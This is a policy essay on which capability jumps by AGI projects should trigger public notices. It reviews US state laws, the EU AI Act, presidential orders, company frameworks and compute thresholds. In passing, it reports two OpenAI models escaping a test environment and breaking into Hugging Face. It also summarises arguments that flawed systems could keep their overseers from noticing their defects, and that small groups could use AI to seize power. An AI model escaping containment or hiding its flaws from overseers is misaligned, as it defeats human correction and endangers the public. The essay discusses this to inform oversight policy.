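# Defining the capability jumps that an AGI project must announce to the public

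## What a capability notice is and why a project might owe one

A capability notice is a public statement that an AI developer must make when one of its systems reaches a specified level of ability. Reaching that level triggers the duty, so it can apply even to a developer that has no plan to sell or mention the system.

The developers discussed here are AGI projects, meaning private or state-backed organisations trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work). Such a project trains and tests a model, then usually uses it internally before, or instead of, releasing it. During this internal use, the project's best system may be well ahead of anything outsiders have seen. A trigger is a measurable condition that obliges the project to issue a notice, and a capability jump is a gain large enough to meet a trigger. Some proposals would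 send the notice only to a regulator, but here "notice" on its own means a public one.

### What a notice is not

Unlike an incident report, a capability notice would be due when a model gains a great deal of ability, even if nothing has gone wrong. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, as Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* OpenAI was reporting an incident when it acknowledged that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI*.

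A release announcement accompanies a product, but a developer can also disclose a model's capabilities without releasing it. The clearest case is Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for this model, which it had no intention at the time of releasing to the public, according to CPPPE's *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland. The card's content was very nearly that of a capability notice, but Anthropic published it because of an unusual decision by the company, not because of a trigger that outsiders could have identified beforehand.

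A pause threshold requires a project to stop work, whereas a project that has given a capability notice may carry on training immediately. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged Congress to bar developers for 60 to 90 days from using a new frontier model to train its successors, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) proposes a hybrid in which a developer could use a model to build its successor only after the public has had that model for 90 days.

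### The seven parts of a rule

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report on their internal models every 90 days, or sooner if there is a "significant change" in how they use them, and they leave it to later work to say what a significant change is. Most of the difficulty sits in that phrase. To replace it with something that a project can obey and an outsider can check, the author of a rule has to fix seven things:

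1. The measure: the quantity to watch, such as a test score.
2. The level: the value of that quantity, or the size of gain, that meets the trigger.
3. The baseline: the earlier level or rate of progress from which a gain counts.
4. The start of the clock, which might be the end of training, the first test result or the first day of internal use.
5. Who decides that the project has met the trigger: the project, an outside evaluator or a public office.
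6. The deadline.
7. The content of the notice.

If the author leaves a part out, the project will fill it in. The parts also depend on each other. For example, a 14-day deadline does little if the 14 days start only when the project's own staff declare a test result final.

### What there is to measure

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A project can count it without testing the model. But better algorithms produce more capable models from the same number of operations, so analysts also use effective compute, an adjusted figure in which equal values mean roughly equal capability.

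A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The score depends on the model, the harness, and elicitation. The harness is the software around the model during the test (its tools, memory, and number of attempts). Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting the model's best performance.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), made by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart. Anthropic computes its own version, partly from internal benchmarks, and scores on the two are not directly comparable. On Anthropic's version, Mythos Preview scored about 161 and Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, scored about 153, as read from the company's graph in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. At the earlier pace, a gain of that size had taken roughly six months, which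 makes this a clear example of a capability jump.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* gives a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, then OpenAI's newest model. It cautions that the measurements covered only public models and left out any better ones the companies had internally.

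### The case for publicity

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project, made the fullest argument for notices in the project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He defined AGI as a system at least as good as the best human at every cognitive task, and saw a good chance that someone would train one before 2030. He predicted that, by default, only a few teams, the leadership and the security staff would know about it for some months. He guessed at the time that a frontier capability typically exists for about 3 to 9 months before the public hears of it. He expected leaders to extend this interval once their system could automate their own research, because they would fear a backlash, competitors and a forced shutdown. He noted that the managers of the Manhattan Project hid it from Congress partly because they feared for their funding.

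A few dozen people would then have to find out whether the system was trustworthy. An equally small group of company leaders and some executive branch officials would read their reports and decide which worries to dismiss. Kokotajlo thinks this is too few people because, while engineers can notice and repair some flaws, others lead the system to stop them from noticing. He expects hurried, largely automated development to produce at least a few of these hidden flaws, and a single one could be catastrophic in a system that is more capable than its overseers and has wide permissions. He thinks the most likely outcome is a misaligned system, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, run by people who believe it is aligned.

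Even if they are right that the system is aligned, the same small group would hold unprecedented power. They could instruct the system to help them take over the government. Kokotajlo also describes lesser temptations. For example, leaders who fear a trial for reckless decisions might ask their AI how to avoid one. He does not think the White House would be much of a check, because a project has good reason to bring the President in early, and a President who already shares the secret will see a whistleblower as a traitor.

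Kokotajlo says he is not confident in all this, and is even less confident in any particular policy. The core of the case does not depend on his odds of catastrophe, only on the gap being real and few people doing the judging. His remedies go well beyond a notice. He wants a project that reaches specified benchmark scores to publish its best internal results on every capability of interest, open its internal models to at least ten thousand outside researchers, and maintain a public safety case, a written argument for why the system will not cause a catastrophe.

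Later estimates of the gap are mostly shorter. Buck, in *How useful is the information you get*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, recalls that OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before release and kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for ten months. The first gap is within Kokotajlo's range, and the second is a month beyond it. Buck now estimates that working inside a leading company gives about 2.5 months of foresight, counting all safety-relevant information and not just capabilities. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* estimates that undisclosed models were about two months ahead of the public frontier in early 2026. *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues, says that Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before it was announced.

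Months are an unreliable measure of a capability lead, though, when progress speeds up. Brinton calculates in *If it's not safe for the public* that from late February to late September 2026, Anthropic's internal models led its public ones by an average of about 5 points on the company's version of the ECI. That lead equals about two months of progress at the 28.8 points a year that Anthropic estimated for its recent pace, but nearly four months at the earlier pace of 15.5. The calendar gap may also be lengthening again. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic had three unreleased models in early November, the oldest of which had finished training in July.

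### The 2024 proposal

The idea of a notice is older than the essay. In October 2024, weeks after California's governor vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047, Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed four transparency measures in Time's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They still disagreed about the bill, but they agreed that the public cannot deliberate about systems it has never heard of, and that a world-changing capability known only to a company and top government officials would be incompatible with a republic. Under their first measure, the public should be told when a leading developer observes that it has reached a "novel and major capability", as measured by its own safety plan. The developer would disclose that it had reached the capability without revealing how. A government institute could make the announcement without naming the company.

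The America First Policy Institute's 2026 proposal has a different purpose, national security, and would send disclosures only to government agencies. Comparing the two proposals shows how much a short proposal leaves unspecified.

| Part | Ball and Kokotajlo | America First Policy Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Capabilities in the project's own safety plan | Classified government benchmarks, at first for cyber |
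| Level | "Novel and major" | Equal to the company's best, or better |
| Baseline | Not stated | The company's own best model |
| Start of the clock | The developer's first observation | The moment a system reaches the level, at any stage of development |
| Who decides | The developer, by its own plan | Not stated who would run the tests |
| Deadline | Not stated | Immediate |
| Content | That the capability exists, not how | Access to the model itself |

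Ball and Kokotajlo leave the hardest parts to the project. A developer that writes a vague safety plan, or defines its capabilities so that no test result quite meets the definitions, would not have to announce anything. The institute's version is harder to evade, but it doesn't require any gain in capability. A system that only matches the company's best qualifies, and a busy laboratory might produce such a system every few weeks.

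### What notices are said to cost

Developers object that notices help rivals. The best evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, which spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to redact, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that fuller disclosure risked giving others a roadmap.

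METR could still share its highest-level conclusions freely, which partly supports the distinction Ball and Kokotajlo drew between the fact of a capability and the method. But readers must take those conclusions largely on trust. Even a bare fact may help a competitor. Charnock and colleagues mention early news of a training run, and they worry that news of computing power being shifted to internal use could push others to speed up. Kokotajlo once thought so too, but now believes that rivals will race about as hard either way.

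Another drawback of notices is that they can cause alarm. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, from more than two dozen sources, that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI thought some unreleased models were too dangerous to release. Members of Congress demanded oversight. IBTimes UK reported that Anthropic's shares fell below their offering price in premarket trading that morning, but did not show that the news caused the fall. The National reported that the shares were up by more than 8% six days later. The episode is weak evidence against notices, since nobody had given one. The public heard from anonymous staff, without scores or an agreed level for judging the danger. A notice is also meant to cause some alarm if the capability warrants it.

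False alarms are harder to excuse. METR found that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores on its version of the ECI had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR allowed for a range of 1.3 to 3 times for the company's progress as a whole and gave reasons to doubt the figure in either direction. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real gain, and growth in the baseline years may have been unusually slow. But further automation of research could make the estimate too low. If a rule required a notice when the pace of progress doubled, whether Anthropic owed one would depend on which end of the interval one believed.

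The choice of baseline can change the answer even more. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives two of Anthropic's estimates from the same series of models: the pace rose 1.86-fold if the faster trend starts at Opus 4.5, and 4.28-fold if it starts at Opus 4.6. If several notices announce jumps that are later revised down, the public will stop reading the notices.

### When one project dominates

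Competition now partly substitutes for a notice by pushing companies to release their strong models. A company that withholds one loses customers to a competitor that doesn't, so Buck doubts that OpenAI could stay silent for seven months again. He expects the pressure to reverse if one company gets far ahead, for instance because its models are speeding up its research. Patel explains that the leader might then stop releasing its best models altogether, because each release takes work on safeguards, interfaces, cloud security and legal review that slows internal research, and near-term sales matter little compared with reaching superintelligence first. A developer can also release nothing from the start. The America First Policy Institute gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, which has never released a model and whose work the US government has no visibility into.

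Outsiders can also gauge a leading project's capabilities from its rivals' models, but only while those rivals stay close. In 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the closed frontier by about four months, or 8 points, on Epoch AI's index, so outsiders have a fair idea of what the frontier can do. If a project were years ahead, a trigger worded as "better than any public model" would apply to every model it trained and could not single out the latest jump. The baseline has to be the project's own previous best, which only its own records show. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one step at Mythos, but that this argument fails once the internal models are included. METR saw those internal results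 because Anthropic invited it in. A project without competitors has less reason to invite anyone, so the rule would have to require access.

If the dominant project belongs to a state, who receives the notice matters more than any of the numbers. The institute would send its disclosures to bodies such as the National Security Agency and the Treasury, which makes sense when a private company holds the secret. In a state project, such agencies may already know it. Kokotajlo expects officials of that kind to be among the few making the decisions anyway, so a notice sent only to them might inform no one new.

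## What law and company policy already require to be announced

No American law in force in November 2026 requires a developer to tell the public that one of its models has become much more capable. The closest rules require developers to publish a report when they release a model. Some rules also require reports on models that only the developer's staff use, but those reports go to officials in confidence.

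California, New York and Illinois have passed closely matching laws. California's SB 53, whose final text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), has applied since January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect the same day, but developers need no safety framework or audit until 1 January 2028. The table compares these laws with the European rules, two presidential orders and a proposal from Anthropic.

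| Rule | What sets off the duty | Recipient | Deadline | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: release report | Deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | The public | At or before deployment | Yes, with redactions |
| SB 53: internal-use summary | An assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | No |
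| RAISE Act | The same two events | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | As in California | Release report only |
| SB 315 | The same two events, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | The public; the state emergency management agency | As in California; audit report within 30 days of receipt | Release report and redacted audit |
| EU AI Act | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP | European Commission | Two weeks | The Commission publishes a list of models |
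| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Placing a model with systemic risk on the market | The Commission's AI Office | By market entry, with some exceptions | A summary, where necessary |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Training, or planning to train, above 10^26 FLOP | US Commerce Department | Ongoing | No |
| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | Reaching a cyber threshold | US agencies | Up to 30 days before release to other partners | No |
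| Anthropic's framework (proposal) | Six months passing, or releasing a more capable model | The public | Every six months; at release | Yes, with redactions |

### The state laws

A developer comes under the state laws once it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This threshold only determines who is covered, and crossing it does not require a report on the model. New York and Illinois require large developers to file a statement before they develop a frontier model there, but the statement lists owners, addresses and contacts.

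The public duty begins when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving it to even one business partner for its own work would count. Giving it to an outside tester wouldn't count, because the definition excludes access mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Use by the developer's own staff doesn't count either.

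A small developer's report need only give a website, a contact address, the release date, the model's languages and kinds of output, its intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer, with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card containing this information meets the requirement. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares frontier rules up to June 2026, finds that the more ambitious state bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. The release report fits that pattern, since the leading companies were already publishing system cards.

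Every three months, large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. California lets the developer specify another reasonable schedule in writing, while in New York the office must agree to any other schedule. All three laws exempt these summaries from public-records requests. New York's exemption appears to cite the wrong section (1421 instead of 1422, which contains the duty), but the office must still limit access to authorised staff.

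These summaries are about risk, and the laws define catastrophic risk narrowly. The definition covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage, because a model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. A developer whose new model is far better at mathematics or AI research has to tell the state only what it has concluded about those dangers. No duty in these laws depends on how much a model has improved, so the laws also set no baseline for measuring improvement.

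California's legislators wrote in the law's findings that more awareness of frontier AI capabilities would benefit public trust, and that incident reports would help the government respond if dangerous capabilities emerged. However, an incident is a late sign of a dangerous capability. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to three of the law's definitions, which do not include "deploy".

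From 2028, New York's office must publish a yearly report that includes any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, except trade secrets and security matters. The office could use the report to describe how capable internal models have become, without naming companies. Illinois has a similar provision from 2029, but California's yearly report covers only critical safety incidents.

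### The European rules

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws under which training alone can trigger a reporting deadline. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which puts it in the category of models with systemic risk. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition or of learning that it will. Companies plan their computing budgets in advance, so they can know this before training ends. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

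This list comes closer to a capability notice than anything in American law, but it conveys little about capability. An entry shows that a model is in the category, but not whether it is slightly better than the last one or far better, and the largest developers' new models now routinely pass 10^25 FLOP.

The Act's duties fall on providers that put models on the EU market, so it is less clear how they apply to models kept for internal use. Recital 97, which guides interpretation, excludes a developer's own model when it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer training a model for sale would probably have to notify the Commission during training, but one that planned to keep the model could argue that it had no duties under the Act. It is an open question whether a model that writes most of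 the code for a company's commercial products is "essential" to them.

The EU Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Those who sign its safety chapter send the AI Office their safety framework and, normally by the time a model reaches the market, a report on its capabilities and risks. They publish summaries of these documents only if this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

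### Two presidential orders

For about 15 months, the US government required companies to report on some AI models whether or not they released them, though the reports were not meant for the public. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, used the Defense Production Act to make companies tell the Commerce Department if they were training, or intended to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to describe their training plans, say who held the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and how those weights were protected, and share the results of safety tests. The department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

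Trump's own order, number 14409 of 2 June 2026, replaces computing power with a test of cyber ability as the criterion. The order, published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack, which helps explain why the order measures only cyber ability.

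The order sets a capability trigger that can apply to models still under development, but participation is voluntary. A developer may ask whether its model qualifies, and may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order rules out using this section to create a compulsory licence or prior approval. It doesn't require anyone to announce that a model has met the trigger, and outsiders couldn't check because the test is classified.

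### Proposals in Congress

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) recommends requiring some developers to publish a risk report at least every six months. The requirement would apply to those that train models above 10^25 FLOP and have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research and development budget above $1 billion. Each report would address the dangers of biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control and automated research, and describe material changes in capability since the previous report. It would cover every model the developer offers to outsiders and "any substantially riskier models the developer deploys internally".

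That last clause comes closer than anything else in these texts to a public notice about an unreleased system. It uses the previous report as a baseline, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of the developer's account. But the developer would initially decide what counts as "substantially riskier", and a model that went into use just after one report could remain undisclosed for nearly six months.

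In October 2026 Anthropic took a draft federal bill to Congress. A company spokesperson said the bill represented the June proposals, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that it would require public reports on new models and give evaluators 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department of an "imminent enumerated risk". Neither account mentions the clause on riskier internal models. The 72-hour report would go to the department rather than the public, and a capability gain alone would not trigger it, because the evaluator would have to find an imminent danger.

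The bill would also override state rules on public risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. If the override covers the quarterly internal-use summaries and the bill doesn't replace them, officials would know less about unreleased models than they do now. In June, Anthropic had argued that Congress should override state law only with a regime at least as strong as the best measures in its framework.

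In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi considers Anthropic's draft stronger on transparency than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July, but weaker on enforcement. He quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who calls the draft "pretty reasonable" but notes that it gives agencies almost no power to write detailed rules, whereas the FRONTIER Act gives them a great deal. That power matters for a capability trigger because any fixed test score will go out of date and someone will have to change it. A third draft, the Great American AI Act, borrows heavily from the state laws and would suspend state rules on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. On 5 November, Baker Botts still described Anthropic's bill as an early, private draft and one of several competing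 proposals.

### What companies promise to publish

Most of the promises to publish in the large developers' own safety frameworks also depend on release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) commits the company to publish its capability tests and its reasons for going ahead when it makes a major deployment. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (revised September 2025) says the company aims to share information with the appropriate government authorities if a model reaches one of its critical capability levels and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (rewritten February 2026) relies on periodic public risk reports, the practice the company later recommended to Congress.

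State law has made some of these promises enforceable. A large developer in California must comply with the framework it publishes under SB 53, and a breach carries a penalty of up to $1 million. In New York and Illinois, the maximum rises to $3 million for repeat violations. A company could therefore bind itself to announce internal capability jumps by writing that promise into its framework. It could later remove the promise if it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, so the state may not be able to enforce a promise found only in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy.

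The more precisely a company describes what it will announce, the easier it is for an attorney general to prove that the company failed to announce it. A cautious legal department will therefore prefer vague wording or none at all.

### A test case: a capability jump with no release

Suppose a company with several billion dollars in revenue and offices in all three states finishes training a model in January 2027, using 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The model scores 8 points above its predecessor on the company's version of the ECI, roughly the gain from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Staff use it for research for five months. No outsider gets access, and nothing goes wrong.

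None of the three states would require a public report, because the company has not deployed the model. All three would require a confidential summary of any assessment the company had made of catastrophic risk from using the model internally. Illinois gives no later starting date for this duty, so it appears to apply from January 2027 like the rest of the act. The EU would probably require the company to notify the Commission if it meant to sell the model in Europe, and the model might then appear on the published list. If the company meant to keep the model to itself, it could plausibly avoid notifying the Commission. Executive Order 14409 would require nothing. The revoked Order 14110 would have required the company to report its training plans and safety-test results to the Commerce Department.

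Under the binding rules, some state officials would certainly learn of the model, and the Commission might. The public could learn of it only through a European list that gives no scores. Under Anthropic's proposed framework, a public report would cover the model if its maker judged it substantially riskier than the models on sale. Of the reports companies have promised, Anthropic's periodic ones are the most likely to mention such a model. OpenAI's promise would not apply until a major deployment, and Google DeepMind's would apply only if serious risk remained after safeguards.

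Even the state officials might not recognise the jump. The law requires a summary of "any assessment", so a company that has not yet assessed the model has nothing to summarise. Skipping the assessment altogether would be risky, because the company's framework must explain how it assesses internal risks and how it reviews those assessments before extensive internal use. But the company writes the framework, so it largely decides when an assessment is due. After completing one, it could report that the risk remains low without disclosing the 8-point gain.

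Timing also weakens the summaries. If the company starts using the model just after sending one, the next is due three months later. Buck and the America First Policy Institute estimated that insiders' lead over the public is shorter than that, so in an ordinary release cycle customers might have the model before the state receives its summary. The summaries would be most useful for models that a company holds back longer than usual, which are also the ones the public knows least about.

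Reuters reached a similar answer in an explainer of 16 September 2026, carried by CNA, which found no broad US requirement to publicly disclose "alarming new capabilities" that had not yet caused concrete harm. Securities rules give listed companies four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident that they judge material to investors, but the test case involves no such incident. The explainer is right about disclosure to the public, but it omits the internal-use summaries and so understates what companies must tell regulators. It also describes SB 53 as requiring companies to disclose their risk assessments to the public, which is true for deployed models but not for internal ones.

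Small changes to the case can greatly change what the company must disclose. If it lets one customer use the model, it must publish a report by the day that access begins. If it has no revenue, it is not a large frontier developer and does not have to send even the confidential summaries, however much computing power it uses. A well-funded laboratory that sells nothing, such as Safe Superintelligence, could be exempt in this way. Anthropic's alternative test, $1 billion a year in research spending, would cover the biggest of these projects.

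Whether a law applies can also depend on where a model is built and used. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three state laws amount to a national standard, because developers will deploy and operate their models in those states as well as everywhere else. That reasoning is weaker for a model used only inside the company. New York's act covers only models that a developer builds, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, so a project could keep its best system outside the act by building and running it entirely elsewhere.

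### If the project belongs to a state

Almost all of these duties are written for private developers. New York and Illinois define a "person" with a list of private bodies ending in "any other nongovernmental organization", so neither law appears to cover a government laboratory. New York also exempts the Empire AI consortium, a publicly backed research computing project. All three states' definitions of catastrophic risk exclude risks from lawful federal government activity. The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

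SB 53 might only partly cover a private company working for the federal government, because the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract. If the government hired the leading developer under a contract with a secrecy clause, the clause might well override the requirement to send California quarterly summaries, and the state might not learn that it had stopped receiving anything important. Executive Order 14409 would be little help, since the agencies that receive voluntary disclosures under it could be the project's own customers.

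## Triggers based on computing power

Most of the laws now in force use training compute only to decide which developers they cover. A notice rule could instead use it as the trigger, requiring a project to tell the public whenever it begins a training run above a certain size.

### Counting the operations

A standard estimate of the compute needed to train a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and N then counts only those active parameters.

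Training a model with 10^12 active parameters on 2 × 10^13 tokens would therefore take 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, just over the level at which the American state laws begin to apply.

An outsider who knows neither number can estimate the compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. For example, 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each sustaining about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would need about 69 days to train this model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total capacity of five leading developers, but capacity only sets an upper limit on the size of a run. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users.

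### Notice before the model exists

A project chooses the size of its model, gathers the data and reserves the chips before training starts, so it knows roughly how much compute it will use, but it can't know the test scores until there is a model to test. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives this as the reason governments use compute as a stand-in for capability. People often learn what a system can do only after it has been trained or even released, when it may already have done harm or been obtained by people who would misuse it.

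The 69 days in the example cover pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. A notice on the first day would reach the public about ten weeks before that stage ended, and further training and testing would follow. A trigger that depends on the new model's test results can't give that much warning.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) add in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that tests for dangerous abilities miss dangers nobody has thought of, whereas anyone can count operations without guessing what might go wrong. They want to stop training above a certain level, a much stronger measure than requiring an announcement, but their argument applies to both.

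### How a fixed level goes out of date

If better algorithms and data cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of r each year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP takes 10^26 / r^t FLOP after t years. Researchers disagree widely about r, partly because they measure different things.

The most cited figure for how fast pre-training becomes more efficient is 3× a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated in 2024 that the pre-training compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months for this estimate. Halving every 8.4 months is about 2.7× a year, which most writers round up to 3. The estimate excludes all improvements in post-training, the training that follows pre-training.

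In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate a rate of 6× a year. They used the method behind the ECI to put 179 models on one capability scale, then measured how much capability rose with compute within three families of Meta's Llama models, each with its own fixed training recipe. From this, they calculated how much of the progress at the frontier the extra compute could not explain. The estimate covers mostly pre-training and excludes distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a stronger model. It ranged from 1× to 50× a year, depending on the Llama family.

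The 16× figure is from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by MIRI, a nonprofit research institute. The paper covers 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, it identifies the least compute any model had needed to reach that score and measures how fast that minimum fell. The median was 16× a year, and a weighted average was about 60×.

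| Yearly improvement | What the estimate covers | Compute needed after two years | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6× | Frontier models, without distillation | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 16× | Catching up with an earlier score, by any method | 3.9 × 10^23 | 10 months |

The choice of rate should depend on which developers the level has to catch. Followers can copy published methods and train on a stronger model's outputs, so 16× is the best guide to how soon they could reach a known capability without meeting the trigger. A leading project that reaches a capability first has no stronger model to learn from, so 3× or 6× is more relevant.

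All of these rates are uncertain. A critic commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* pointed out that some of its detailed results were as low as about 1.2× a year and others above 19,000×, and that newer models may simply be better prepared for the benchmarks. The same critic still expected that by September 2026 some model would match a DeepSeek model from a year earlier with about a thirteenth of the compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10× a year when counting all training, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. Across that interval, the compute needed after two years ranges from 4 × 10^22 to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

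There may not be a single rate of algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM, and finds that the Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run, from 6.3× at 10^15 FLOP to 26× at 3 × 10^16. The switch to Transformers accounts for 72% of the efficiency gains measured on a log scale. The experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, so applying the result to today's models takes a very long extrapolation, but it is a good reason not to use a rate measured on small models to adjust a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

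A fixed level also becomes too low for the leading projects. Compute for the largest training runs has grown about 5× a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At that pace, a project whose largest run uses 10^26 FLOP today will use 2.5 × 10^27 in two years, and even its minor models may pass the old level. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that the number of models above any fixed level will rise by more each year. A regulator would have to raise the level to avoid getting too many notices, even though it has to be lowered to keep catching the same capability.

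*The Closing Window* (2026), which is about preventing catastrophically dangerous models, favours lowering the level, but warns that the approach would probably become unworkable if such a model could eventually be trained on a single consumer chip. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel revise the level whenever a model matches earlier performance with less compute. This would keep the level current, but the panel would need trustworthy capability tests and a starting point. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international AI agreements, which would ban training at levels ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

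### What the count leaves out

GPT-5 is the most awkward case for a compute trigger because OpenAI probably used less compute for its final training run than for that of GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Earlier GPT generations had each used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that, on that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training alone.

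Yet GPT-5 was a much better model than GPT-4.5. Ho and colleagues scored it at 2.65 on their scale and GPT-4.5 at 2.09, when the frontier was rising by about 0.55 a year. If OpenAI had been required to announce each training run larger than all its previous ones, it would probably have had to announce GPT-4.5 but could have left GPT-5 unannounced, even though GPT-5's gain over GPT-4.5 equaled about a year of progress.

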